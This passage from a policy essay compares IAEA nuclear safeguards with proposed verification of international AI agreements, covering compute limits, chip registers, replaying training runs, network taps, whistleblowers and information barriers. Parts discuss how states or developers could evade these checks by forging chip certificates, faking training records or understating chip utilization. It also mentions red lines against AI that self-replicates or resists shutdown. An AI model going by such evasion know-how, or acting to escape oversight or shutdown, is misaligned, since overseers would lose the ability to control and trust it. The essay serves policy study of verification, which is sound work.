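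Specialists dispute the quantities. Moore notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about who is building the bomb. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites an argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about one-eighth as large. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium figure would make inspections about twice as frequent. Lower figures mean more inspections, and the agency is chronically short of money. Partly for this reason, inspectors still use the figures for highly and low-enriched uranium that the IAEA published in 1980. Those figures may be too high, but inspectors can plan around them because they don't change.

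### Where safeguards have fallen short

In the 1980s, inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found it all there. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium in secret, partly in other buildings at the same site. The IAEA discovered the extent of the program only after the 1991 Gulf War, and the Additional Protocol was largely a response to that failure.

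The failure in North Korea was different because the inspectors detected the violation. In 1992 North Korea told them it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but their samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. When the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. It tested its first bomb in 2006.

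The IAEA could not force North Korea to open the sites, because enforcement is up to other states. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) shows how much enforcement depended on politics in Iran's case. After whistleblowers revealed a secret nuclear program, the IAEA confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations, and the sanctions that followed led to negotiations. Under a deal that took effect in 2016, Iran cut back its program and accepted extensive inspections, but the United States withdrew from the deal two years later.

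Since the strikes of June 2025, Iran has kept inspectors out of all the sites that Israel and the United States bombed. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. It also cannot establish how much of the 440.9 kg is left.

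Iran told the IAEA in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", Murphy reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). When Afina and Lewis praised the IAEA's record in 2023, they counted Iran as a success "thus far". The case is a warning for AI treaties that combine inspections with airstrikes, because an attack can end the inspections that would show what survived it.

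A second limitation, which matters more for AI, is that the IAEA's full safeguards do not apply to the NPT's five nuclear powers. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports conclusions for them only about "selected facilities". Each country offers a list of sites, and the IAEA chooses which ones to inspect. Their agreements also allow these countries to withdraw material from safeguards.

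An agency that copied these rules would have the least authority over the United States and China, which lead in AI. OpenAI's proposal avoids this problem in principle by covering every project above a threshold, but the two countries would have to accept much more intrusive inspection than they ever have from the IAEA.

### The same steps for AI

The nearest AI equivalent to the significant quantity is a limit on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Inspectors could apply each of the IAEA's steps to such a limit, though some steps would be harder to apply than others.

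| What the IAEA does | Nearest AI equivalent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Receives declarations of material and facilities | Receives declarations of large data centers and training runs | Companies hold most of the information and may regard it as a trade secret |
| Balances the accounts | Compares the work a data center could have done with the work it reports | A small gap in the accounts can hide a forbidden run |
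| Uses seals and cameras | Seals server racks and monitors chips or networks | A seal can show that a chip stayed in place, but not what it computed |
| Inspects sites | Checks chips, logs and samples of the work | A thorough check may expose secrets |
| Looks for undeclared activity | Looks for hidden data centers using satellites, power records and chip sales | Small data centers look like ordinary buildings |
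| Draws a conclusion about the whole state | Judges whether there is any sign of undeclared training | A finished model is a file that someone can copy or smuggle in |

Inspectors at a data center would face an accounting problem like the one at the plutonium plant. A data center with 10,000 H100 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second (about 40% of its peak speed), could do about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in a year. If inspectors could not account for 1% of that, the missing 1.3 × 10^24 operations would exceed the 10^24 that MIRI's draft treaty allows for a training run.

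Hidden sites are an even bigger problem. A data center with 10,000 H100s is close to the smallest that satellites can reliably find, and it could do 10^24 operations in about three days. Inspectors would therefore have to rely mainly on tracking chips before they are installed.

### A target that moves

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, whereas the explosive power of a given amount of plutonium stays the same. Kamel (2024) concludes in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy* that a significant quantity defined in compute "will always be a moving target."

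If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a model that needs C operations today will need C / g^t after t years. At a threefold improvement each year, a model that needed 10^26 operations would need

10^26 / 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24

after three years. A treaty that banned runs above 10^26 would by then permit models far more capable than the ones it was meant to stop.

The rate is uncertain. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance was halving about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. Across that range, matching the performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations would take between about 7 × 10^23 and 1.7 × 10^25 operations three years later. Negotiators setting a limit would thus not know, to within a factor of 20, what it would permit after three years.

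The dispute over the significant quantity concerns a factor of about eight, and the IAEA has not had to change its figures. By comparison, with a threefold improvement each year, a compute limit would become eight times too high in less than two years.

Inspectors would also have less time to catch a violation. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example need about 290 days to do 10^26 operations, so an inspector who visited every six months would have a good chance of arriving during the run. After three years of threefold annual improvement, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 11 days. The IAEA already deals with times that short for plutonium metal, but it does not have to shorten its inspection schedule every year.

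MIRI's limit of 16 top-end chips outside monitored facilities has the same weakness. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to do 10^24 operations, so nobody could secretly break the training limit with them in a reasonable time. But if training became three times as efficient each year, after three years the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about 67 days. This helps explain why MIRI would also restrict research, including work that makes training more efficient. Such research is much harder to inspect than chips, because a better training method may be a few pages of mathematics.

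An agency could lower its limit every year instead. If efficiency tripled each year, the agency would have to cut the limit from 10^26 to 3.7 × 10^24 within three years, which would bring many more companies and universities under inspection. They would object, and the agency would need more money. Members might agree in advance on a formula for lowering the limit, but they would still have to agree on how fast efficiency was improving.

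### What the nuclear specialists would do instead

Ian Stewart questions the threat more than the inspections. In 2023 he accepted that safeguards give confidence that states are not diverting nuclear material. But he argued that nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world, and that states act together only after they agree on what a threat is and that it is real. According to *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, Digital Watch's summary of his article, he also stressed that AI is intangible and private companies dominate it. He would first identify specific paths to catastrophe and then design controls for them.

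This order makes sense, because the path determines what inspectors should measure. If the main danger is a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen, controls on laboratories that make DNA may do more good than counting chips, which matter more if the danger is an intelligence recursion. The evidence on some dangers has grown since 2023. AI models can now break into hardened computer networks without human help, though that is far from a demonstrated path to extinction. People who fear superintelligence would reply that the decisive evidence might arrive too late to act on.

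Private companies dominate AI more than they do nuclear power, but this is less of an obstacle to an international agency than it seems. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. Private utilities also run many nuclear power plants, and the IAEA reaches them through their governments, which make the legal commitments and require the companies to keep accounts of their nuclear material.

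Afina and Lewis thought IAEA-style verification would not work for AI, because AI is essentially software and has many ordinary uses, whereas plutonium and highly enriched uranium leave traces so distinctive that routine inspections can expose secret work. They also saw no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, and worried that talk of one was distracting governments from harms AI was already causing.

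They would instead have a regulator modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversee the release of AI products in stages, with audits and risk assessments. Internationally, they suggest a scientific body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, perhaps within an existing agency such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). They like the ITU because it regularly revises its rules on radio frequencies at conferences. But those conferences usually happen every three or four years, and at a threefold improvement each year, a compute limit would be 27 to 81 times too high by the next conference.

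Horowitz and Kahn object to the nuclear comparison as a whole. They point out that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, which supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. They also say that suppliers cannot reliably withhold any of the inputs AI needs. Smugglers have already taken advanced chips to China, and Horowitz and Kahn expect the dominance of a few chip companies to be temporary, partly because export controls give others a reason to develop substitutes. They add that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while AI becomes more useful gradually as it improves.

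Their argument about inputs is stronger against export controls than against inspections. They describe the nonproliferation regime, with the IAEA as a central pillar, as essentially an export cartel. But the supplier countries set their export guidelines in two separate groups, the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the IAEA belongs to neither. Inspectors need something they can measure, whether or not other countries can withhold it. Japan built its own enrichment and reprocessing plants, and the IAEA inspects them. If China learned to make the best chips itself, the United States would lose leverage, but inspectors could still count the chips if China let them in.

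Horowitz and Kahn's point about gradual improvement depends on their forecast that there will be no sharp change. They allow that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, but call it an ambiguous and unproven concept. If their forecast is right, there is no obvious place to put a threshold. But gradual progress before superintelligence will be little help in predicting what happens when someone builds it if the forecast is wrong.

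Horowitz and Kahn would rely on existing regulators and on bodies that set common standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. They also cite the FDA. These are sensible models for AI products that people buy and use, but they would do little about a dangerous system that a company or an army kept to itself. The FDA can inspect a foreign factory because it can keep that factory's drugs out of the American market, but it would have no such leverage over a Chinese military laboratory with nothing to sell.

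### What could carry over

In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Miles Brundage disagrees with Horowitz and Kahn about chips, arguing that computing supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones. The world has only one TSMC and one ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines TSMC depends on, but nine nuclear powers and perhaps soon ten. Even if this concentration is temporary, an agency could use it to build a register of chip owners, though the register would become less complete as other companies learned to make the chips.

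Brundage thinks an international AI agency would need access to the largest data centers and a reputation for neutrality. He argues that the IAEA largely has comparable access to nuclear sites and a similar reputation, and that almost nobody doubted its main findings about Iran, but Iran was bombed anyway. Part of the trouble was that inspectors could measure how much uranium Iran had enriched but could not tell whether its leaders had decided to build a weapon, and the United States and Israel apparently disagreed on that question.

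He expects similar gaps in AI. An agency could probably track the ten largest data centers, but the top thousand would be much harder. The agency might also struggle to tell whether a company had switched off an important safety feature that was slowing its automated research. The Iran deal was meant to keep the country about a year away from a bomb, which left time for diplomacy. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes in AI could take only hours or even seconds, though others might take months. AI auditors could eventually help watch for them, he suggests, but governments would then have to trust the auditors as well as the agency.

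Wasil draws his lessons partly from the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). It can launch a "challenge inspection" of a suspected violator with 12 hours' notice, a power that an AI agency would want. But when the OPCW found Syria in violation in 2021, Russia blocked stronger measures at the Security Council. The United States concluded in 2024 that Russia had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, and by that November the OPCW had not officially investigated. If the United States or China broke an AI treaty, it could likewise veto Security Council measures against it.

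Wasil still thinks such agreements are worthwhile, because an AI treaty would not have to last forever. He wants it to give scientists time to learn how to build advanced AI safely, perhaps in a joint international laboratory. On that view, an agency whose members complied for 20 years and then fell out would have done much of its job. The argument depends on the research succeeding in time, but it is a good reply to people who treat every breakdown of the nuclear regime as proof that an AI version would be useless.

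Krawec examines 24 of the IAEA's tools one at a time, leaving aside whether to create an agency for AI. She rates a database of public information about AI as highly feasible. The IAEA's version collects news reports, scientific papers, social media posts and other material twice a day, and analysts check the results. Independent researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission. She considers voluntary reporting by AI companies moderately feasible, since they already publish documents about their models' abilities and risks. She gives a low rating to lists of all the hardware in each data center, because they would require an authority with the power to demand them.

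Her ratings show how far AI is from real safeguards. The tool she rates lowest is the basis of the IAEA's accounting, and the other two would do little against a determined cheater, who could say little in public and omit things from a voluntary report. They would be more useful together. If a company reported using 20,000 chips while shipping records and job advertisements pointed to 60,000, someone would know to ask about the difference. Krawec recommends this kind of cross-checking, along with an international research program on verification, possibly within the OECD.

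### What would states get in return?

Countries without the bomb accepted safeguards partly in return for peaceful nuclear technology, an exchange diplomats call the NPT's "grand bargain". The IAEA still helps members in good standing get nuclear technology, materials and training. Kamel argues that limits on compute and exports would need a similar political agreement, with transparency and a plan for sharing AI's benefits.

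AI has benefits to share. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, participants proposed regional pools of GPUs that would give countries a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Sharing these chips safely would be harder than sharing nuclear power. Most reactors can run on uranium that is unsuitable for bombs, but the same chips can train a medical model or a dangerous one. Providers could keep the chips in monitored data centers and let other countries use them remotely, but they could then cut those countries off in a dispute.

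A larger problem is that the United States and China don't need anyone to give them AI. Under the NPT, countries without the bomb traded away an option that most of them were not close to using. Under a treaty to prevent superintelligence, the two leading countries would have to give up something they may be close to getting, and computing power for poorer countries would not compensate them. Each could gain assurance that the other had stopped too. That would matter a great deal to a government that feared losing the race or control of its own AI, but very little to one that expected to win safely.

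Poorer countries also have reason to distrust the offer. The five nuclear powers promised in the NPT to negotiate toward disarmament, and all of them still have nuclear weapons. An AI agency that let the leading companies continue under supervision while keeping everyone else below a threshold would look to poorer countries like the same unequal arrangement. A treaty like MIRI's, which stops everyone, would be fairer in this respect but would require much more of the leading companies.

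### Who wants such an agency in late 2026?

Sam Altman called again for an "IAEA for AI" at the 2026 AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, according to Kalak (2026), *Sam Altman calls for “IAEA for AI” at global summit*. Horowitz and Kahn note that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also cited the IAEA as an example. In September, the leaders of major AI companies asked the United Nations to regulate their technology, according to an Associated Press report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards* (2026), but asking for regulation is a much weaker commitment than accepting inspectors.

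Some experienced diplomats support the general idea. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the OPCW, argue that the world has governed nuclear weapons and infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI. The idea has also come up in the contest to succeed António Guterres as UN Secretary-General (AFP, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026).

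Guterres asked governments in November to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). This is more cautious than his 2023 call for an agency like the IAEA. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that he is stepping down, so his successor will have to take up the framework.

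The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that the industry is split. The heads of Nvidia and Meta want to keep developing AI at full speed, but executives connected with Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for slowing down. In September, President Trump brought together top executives to sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation. An international inspectorate could do little without access to American data centers, and a government that prefers self-regulation is unlikely to grant it.

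## Inspection that does not give away secrets

A government that wanted an AI treaty might still refuse to admit inspectors, because someone who can tell whether a company is obeying the rules may also learn how to copy its models or what to bomb in a war. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this danger is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. Fear of cheating does not explain their reluctance, because a state that fears cheating can ask for inspections thorough enough to expose almost any weapons program.

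### The trade-off between transparency and security

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could secretly arm while another monitors it. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would do better by breaking the agreement and using what it has learned to attack or to build up its own forces.

A simplified version of the first condition shows how much monitoring an agreement needs. Let λ be the chance that a secret program succeeds within a given period, such as three months, and τ the chance that monitoring detects it if it has not succeeded. Success brings a gain of G. Either success or detection ends the agreement, which costs the cheater S, the most that the agreement could be worth to it. Ignoring the cost of the program itself, cheating does not pay when

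[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S > λ × G.

Suppose G is 100 and S is 20. If the program has a 5% chance of succeeding in each period, monitoring needs at least a 21% chance of detecting it. If the program has a 15% chance, monitoring needs a 71% chance.

The second condition limits how much monitoring the states can accept. Suppose monitoring with more than a 50% chance of detection would reveal enough to make an attack attractive. The two states can then reach an agreement in the first case but not in the second. Technologies that can deliver a sudden advantage are therefore harder to control, and AI would be one of them if it led to an intelligence recursion.

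A more encouraging result of the model is that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, there would be no ceiling and the states could always reach an agreement, however great the temptation to cheat. A way of inspecting AI that protected secrets would remove the main obstacle. But the result assumes that enough access makes cheating visible and that a cheater cannot gain much in a single period. Neither is certain for AI, because better training methods are hard to inspect and three months might be enough to decide a race.

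Iraq shows how badly the trade-off can turn out. According to Coe and Vaynman, it had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. To be sure the programs had ended, inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security service that had hidden the weapons work. That access could also have put Saddam at risk, because the same service guarded him, the United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. U.S. officials took his refusals as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

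States have had more success where they did not need inspectors. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships, which took years to build where spies could see them. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, which Britain resisted partly because they would have shown how far its stocks of war material had run down. A large data center is about as easy to spot as a battleship under construction, but spotting it does not reveal what its chips are computing.

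These cases show that the trade-off can block an agreement, but not how often it does, because Coe and Vaynman chose only three settings. Domestic politics also matters. Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that the uncertainty that follows a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary.

### The dead zone

Whether inspectors can verify an agreement without exposing too many secrets depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe single out two properties. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. When that is hard, inspectors need to look more closely. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When that use is widespread, close inspection reveals a lot that has nothing to do with the agreement.

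To test this idea, Vaynman and Volpe tried to include every technology that modern states have used as a weapon or weapon platform, and counted 24. They rated each as high or low on both properties. For the first, they considered physical appearance, how states develop and deploy the technology, and how quickly a civilian version can become a military one. For the second, they considered the range of uses and the cost. Several technologies changed over time, so the study covers 29 episodes. For each, they looked at whether states had reached an agreement, what monitoring it involved and what had worried the negotiators.

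| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 episodes, such as long-range rockets since 1970. States reached agreements with various kinds of monitoring. | 16 episodes, such as warships, aircraft and artillery. Most agreements relied on spying or on restricted inspections. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 episodes, such as nuclear and chemical technology. Where states agreed, they often accepted intrusive inspections. | 5 episodes, such as cyberweapons, and drones since 2006. States reached almost no agreements. This is the "dead zone". |

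Vaynman and Volpe judged that 23 episodes strongly supported their theory and one moderately supported it, while five neither supported nor contradicted it.

Space weapons are their best evidence, because the technology changed while the rivals stayed the same. In the 1960s, American intelligence agencies thought they could tell a scientific satellite from a bomb in orbit, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for verification. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and soldiers and businesses increasingly depended on satellites. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle, and the United States refused. The Reagan administration concluded that inspections might reveal what a spacecraft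 was for but would also expose too many other secrets.

The study offers less evidence about the dead zone, which contains only five episodes. One is biotechnology since 1953. Vaynman and Volpe rate it the same as chemical technology, as having few military uses and many civilian ones, with the two hard to tell apart. Yet they put chemical technology in a different category, where inspections are possible. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspections and the Biological Weapons Convention does not, so the placement fits the outcomes better than it fits the ratings. The chemical case suggests that inspections are possible despite wide civilian use if the rules protect companies' trade secrets.

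AI was not among the 24 technologies. The study excludes anything that only forms part of a weapon or improves one, such as a microprocessor. Vaynman and Volpe argue by extension that AI belongs in the dead zone, and they develop the argument in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. A military AI system may look just like a civilian one from the outside, so inspectors would need to see its inner workings. But AI is used so widely in the economy and the armed forces that this could reveal many other secrets. Nuclear inspections are safer, because someone who visits a reactor learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

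This is a strong argument against banning military AI. It is weaker against a ban on superintelligence, which would apply to armies and companies alike, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar possibility in a footnote. Between the world wars, the great powers could have made limits on mechanized forces easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, but their civilian economies would have lost the benefit of those vehicles. MIRI's draft treaty makes a similar bargain, giving up some civilian AI in return for a rule about the size of training runs. Inspectors would still have to distinguish a forbidden run from permitted work on the same chips without learning trade secrets.

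### Checking what the chips did

To let inspectors check AI training without learning a developer's secrets, Yonadav Shavit suggested in 2023 that chips could store occasional fingerprints of the model they were training, which inspectors would compare with the developer's records. A month later, Mauricio Baker argued in a paper on the lessons of nuclear verification that, with enough preparation, the problems would be no worse than those nuclear arms control had managed. Baker then led the RAND paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which goes into much more detail.

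The RAND paper divides verification into four questions: whether a company used its chips as it reported, whether that use complied with the rules, whether the company also used those chips for something it left out, and whether anyone has a large number of undeclared chips. Inspectors need to answer all four well, because a cheater will exploit whichever one they answer worst. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* covers much of the same material.

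A chip register addresses the last question. Inspectors would record who owned each advanced chip when it left the factory, then visit a random sample to check that the chips were still where their owners said. If a country diverted 1% of a million registered chips, enough for a cluster of 10,000, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. They would not find chips that were never registered, such as those from a secret factory. The register would reveal less than most other methods, though it could serve as a list of targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless told each other where their nuclear bases were. Setting up a register would require political authority and staff more than new technology.

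The chips could also keep records themselves. Some already have secure boot, which is supposed to let them run only approved system software. That software could make each chip sign a certificate stating which code and data had produced a model. Another feature, Confidential Computing, could let inspectors test a model without either side seeing the other's information. These features would show the most about what the chips had done and, in principle, reveal only the test results.

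But a country that hacked its own chips could forge the certificates, and it would have plenty of time and physical access. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security feature that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 flaws in its own and AMD's versions of such technology in 2024. China would also have to trust chips from American designers, or the United States would have to trust chips from Chinese designers. Replacing 4 million insecure chips, about a fifth of the world's advanced AI chips, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. The UK AI Security Institute has used some of these features in a trial of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, but partners in a trial have far less reason to cheat than rival states.

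Inspectors could instead check a developer's account of a training run by repeating parts of it. They would pick a stretch at random, start from the copy of the model that the developer saved at that point, apply the declared data and code, and check whether the result was close to the next saved copy. Suppose a developer has divided a run into 1,000 stretches and faked 100 of them. Repeating 22 at random would give inspectors about a 90% chance of hitting a fake. For a run of 10^26 operations, repeating 22 stretches would keep 1,000 H100 chips busy for about two months.

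A dishonest developer might invent records that pass this check, and researchers are still working on tests to expose such fakes. Repeating a run is also risky for an honest developer, because it requires the model, the data and the code. Baker and colleagues suggest a small computing cluster that both sides guard. The inspectors would supply and protect the computers so they could trust the results, while the host would control the room and everything that left it. The host might need to enclose the room in metal to block radio signals.

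An accurate account of one training run does not rule out a second, secret run. To look for one, inspectors could attach devices to the chips or the cables between them. Network taps would record a sample of the data passing between chips, and other sensors would measure things like power use and temperature. If the readings did not match the declared work, the company might be hiding something.

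A company might also understate how fast its chips run. Suppose it says its 10,000 H100s reach 40% of their peak speed, but they actually reach 45%. The declared work then takes up only 89% of the time. Over a year, the remaining time is enough for about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, or 16 times MIRI's limit for a training run. Network taps could narrow the gap by showing the work more directly, but they would handle pieces of the model and its data, so each side would want to check them for hidden transmitters or means of sabotage. In mid-2025, engineers still had to design suitable taps and sensors or find existing ones that would work.

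For now, people may be a better source of information than devices. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs and interviews relatively simple, and both have precedents. Inspectors learned about much of Iraq's biological weapons program only after Saddam's son-in-law defected. An insider could report any kind of violation but could also leak trade secrets, so Baker and colleagues favor narrow programs that keep the reports from the public. However, cheaters could protect themselves by relying on a few loyal people.

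If a secret project needed 200 people, and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one did would be 87%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. As AI takes over work from human researchers, fewer people are left who could report a violation, so an intelligence recursion would be the hardest project for whistleblowers to expose.

The RAND paper describes six layers of verification, including national intelligence agencies, and says that a full version of each could verify compliance on its own. If six independent layers each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, together they would have a 98% chance. In practice the layers would not be independent, because a government able to tamper with its chips could probably also intimidate its engineers. In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that cheaters could get around the chips' own records and the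 attached devices until research made substantial progress.

They also considered only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s would do about 4 × 10^24 operations in two months, so a run just above MIRI's limit of 10^24 could be too small for these methods. Baker and colleagues also don't expect inspectors to be able to enforce a fixed limit forever. They see verification mainly as a way to understand the newest AI and use it for defense before it spreads.

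### Information barriers

Nuclear specialists have worked on a similar problem for decades. A warhead's radiation can help an inspector tell whether it is real, but a full measurement would also reveal details of its design. A device called an information barrier takes the measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only a green or red light.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used a related idea. The United States first demanded "anytime anywhere" inspections, then decided it could not accept them itself. According to Coe and Vaynman, part of the solution was a sensor at a missile plant that showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Both governments came to see inspections as much less dangerous, and the treaty followed.

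Information barriers for warheads have proved harder. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on them from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built and tested one together. No arms treaty has yet relied on such a barrier to confirm that a warhead is genuine. The host worries that the device will leak secrets, and the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to pass fakes. Inspectors can choose one of several copies to use and another to take apart, but the host will not let them take apart the one that has measured a warhead.

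The jointly guarded computing cluster is an information barrier for AI, with the advantage that its pass-or-fail answers carry too little information for inspectors to copy a model. Each answer is a single bit, so 10,000 answers could carry no more than 10,000 bits, roughly 200 words of English, whereas a model with a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each contains 8 trillion bits. Inspectors might still design tests whose answers revealed how a company had improved its training. The company could demand to see the tests first, but it could then prepare to pass them.

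Inspection is also harder for AI than for nuclear weapons because AI chips change faster than warhead designs. An inspection device that took ten years to develop would still be useful for warheads, but one built for this year's AI chips might be obsolete before both sides had finished examining it.

In their 2025 paper, Vaynman and Volpe write that for AI, the security risks of transparency "inevitably" outweigh the benefits of restraint. That claim is too strong, since the missile sensor helped make possible an agreement that had looked impossible a few years earlier. But it would probably have been right if limited to governments that had to rely on the equipment available in 2025.

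### An AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" in which leading states and companies would keep weapons that use AI distinguishable from civilian products, instead of trying to control AI itself. Members could put verifiable watermarks in military AI, run it on special hardware or separate networks, and require that its decisions be traceable. They would audit one another's military systems and supply advanced military AI only to countries that followed the same rules.

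Their model for the cartel is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agreed on rules for their own exports and set stricter ones for outsiders. They expect companies to join for commercial reasons. American chemical companies, for example, stood to lose up to $600 million a year if the Chemical Weapons Convention shut them out of regulated markets. Governments are major buyers of AI, so they could favor companies that followed the cartel's rules.

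Policy can make military and civilian uses of a technology easier to distinguish, as it did with long-range rockets. Missiles and space rockets once used similar launch pads, but by the 1970s the superpowers had put many missiles in underground silos while their space programs kept using open pads. The two became easy to tell apart, so negotiators no longer had to worry that a space program might conceal missiles.

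However, a watermark would be a less reliable sign than a silo. It can show that a system is military, but a state that wanted to hide a weapon would leave it off. Inspectors would then have to look inside civilian systems to find the weapon, which is the problem Vaynman and Volpe set out to avoid. The superpowers each had their own reason to keep using silos, because silos protected their missiles. A rule that military AI must run on isolated networks might last for a similar reason, since such networks are harder to hack.

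Even a perfect cartel would do little to prevent loss of control, the danger that many AI safety writers fear most. A company could build an uncontrollable superintelligence in a civilian data center, for purely commercial purposes, without breaking any rule about military AI. Vaynman and Volpe do not discuss this danger. They also assume that no state could keep a lead secret for long and that the first state to reach AGI would not gain the overwhelming advantage that MAIM's proponents fear. They say that if these assumptions are wrong, the temptation to cheat may be too strong for any agreement.

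In their 2023 study, Vaynman and Volpe suggested another approach, regulating what states do with a technology instead of what they possess. This requires less intrusive inspection, but they acknowledge that states could respond to a violation only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack, but not for an irreversible loss of control over an AI system.

The cartel might still help indirectly to prevent superintelligence. Its members would include many of the states and companies that would have to agree to any halt, and would have practice in auditing one another. Military AI whose decisions people could trace would also be easier to control. But to prevent superintelligence, members would have to restrict their own civilian research, and the commercial reasons Vaynman and Volpe offer for joining the cartel give companies no incentive to do that.

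## Can a breach of a capability red line be detected?

Limits on chips and training runs apply to things that inspectors can count. The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks governments to prohibit certain uses of AI and certain behaviors by AI systems, some of which would give inspectors nothing to count.

### The call and its deadline

The signatories of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, 11 former heads of state and ministers, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Chinese AI company Z.ai signed as an organization. The campaign's examples of possible bans include AI control over nuclear launches, mass surveillance, AI that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction, AI that copies or significantly improves itself without permission, and AI that nobody can shut down immediately. The campaign reports that the same six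 areas of risk came up at all of its workshops, but it is much harder to agree on what counts as a violation than on the areas themselves.

In early December 2026, weeks before the deadline, governments had not agreed on a list of red lines. The closest they had come was a 2025 UN General Assembly resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, which passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The non-binding resolution demands that humans keep control of nuclear command systems, but every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. According to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, an RSIS commentary by Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani, Russia wanted the nuclear powers to discuss the matter among themselves first. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored AI's potential benefits for nuclear command.

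In September 2026, Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), with signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. They asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. Neither the United States nor China was among the countries represented. On November 9, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which promises common evaluation methods and faster sharing of information about serious incidents but prohibits nothing. Later that month, talks on autonomous weapons ended with an agreement to hold more talks, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that American and Russian opposition had weakened the text.

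The United States is the main obstacle to a binding agreement. It supported a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one a year later (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). In September 2026, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). Even a draft resolution on the UN's role in discussing civilian AI passed a committee in November by only 79 votes to 57, and the European Union also objected (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026).

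### Four kinds of red line

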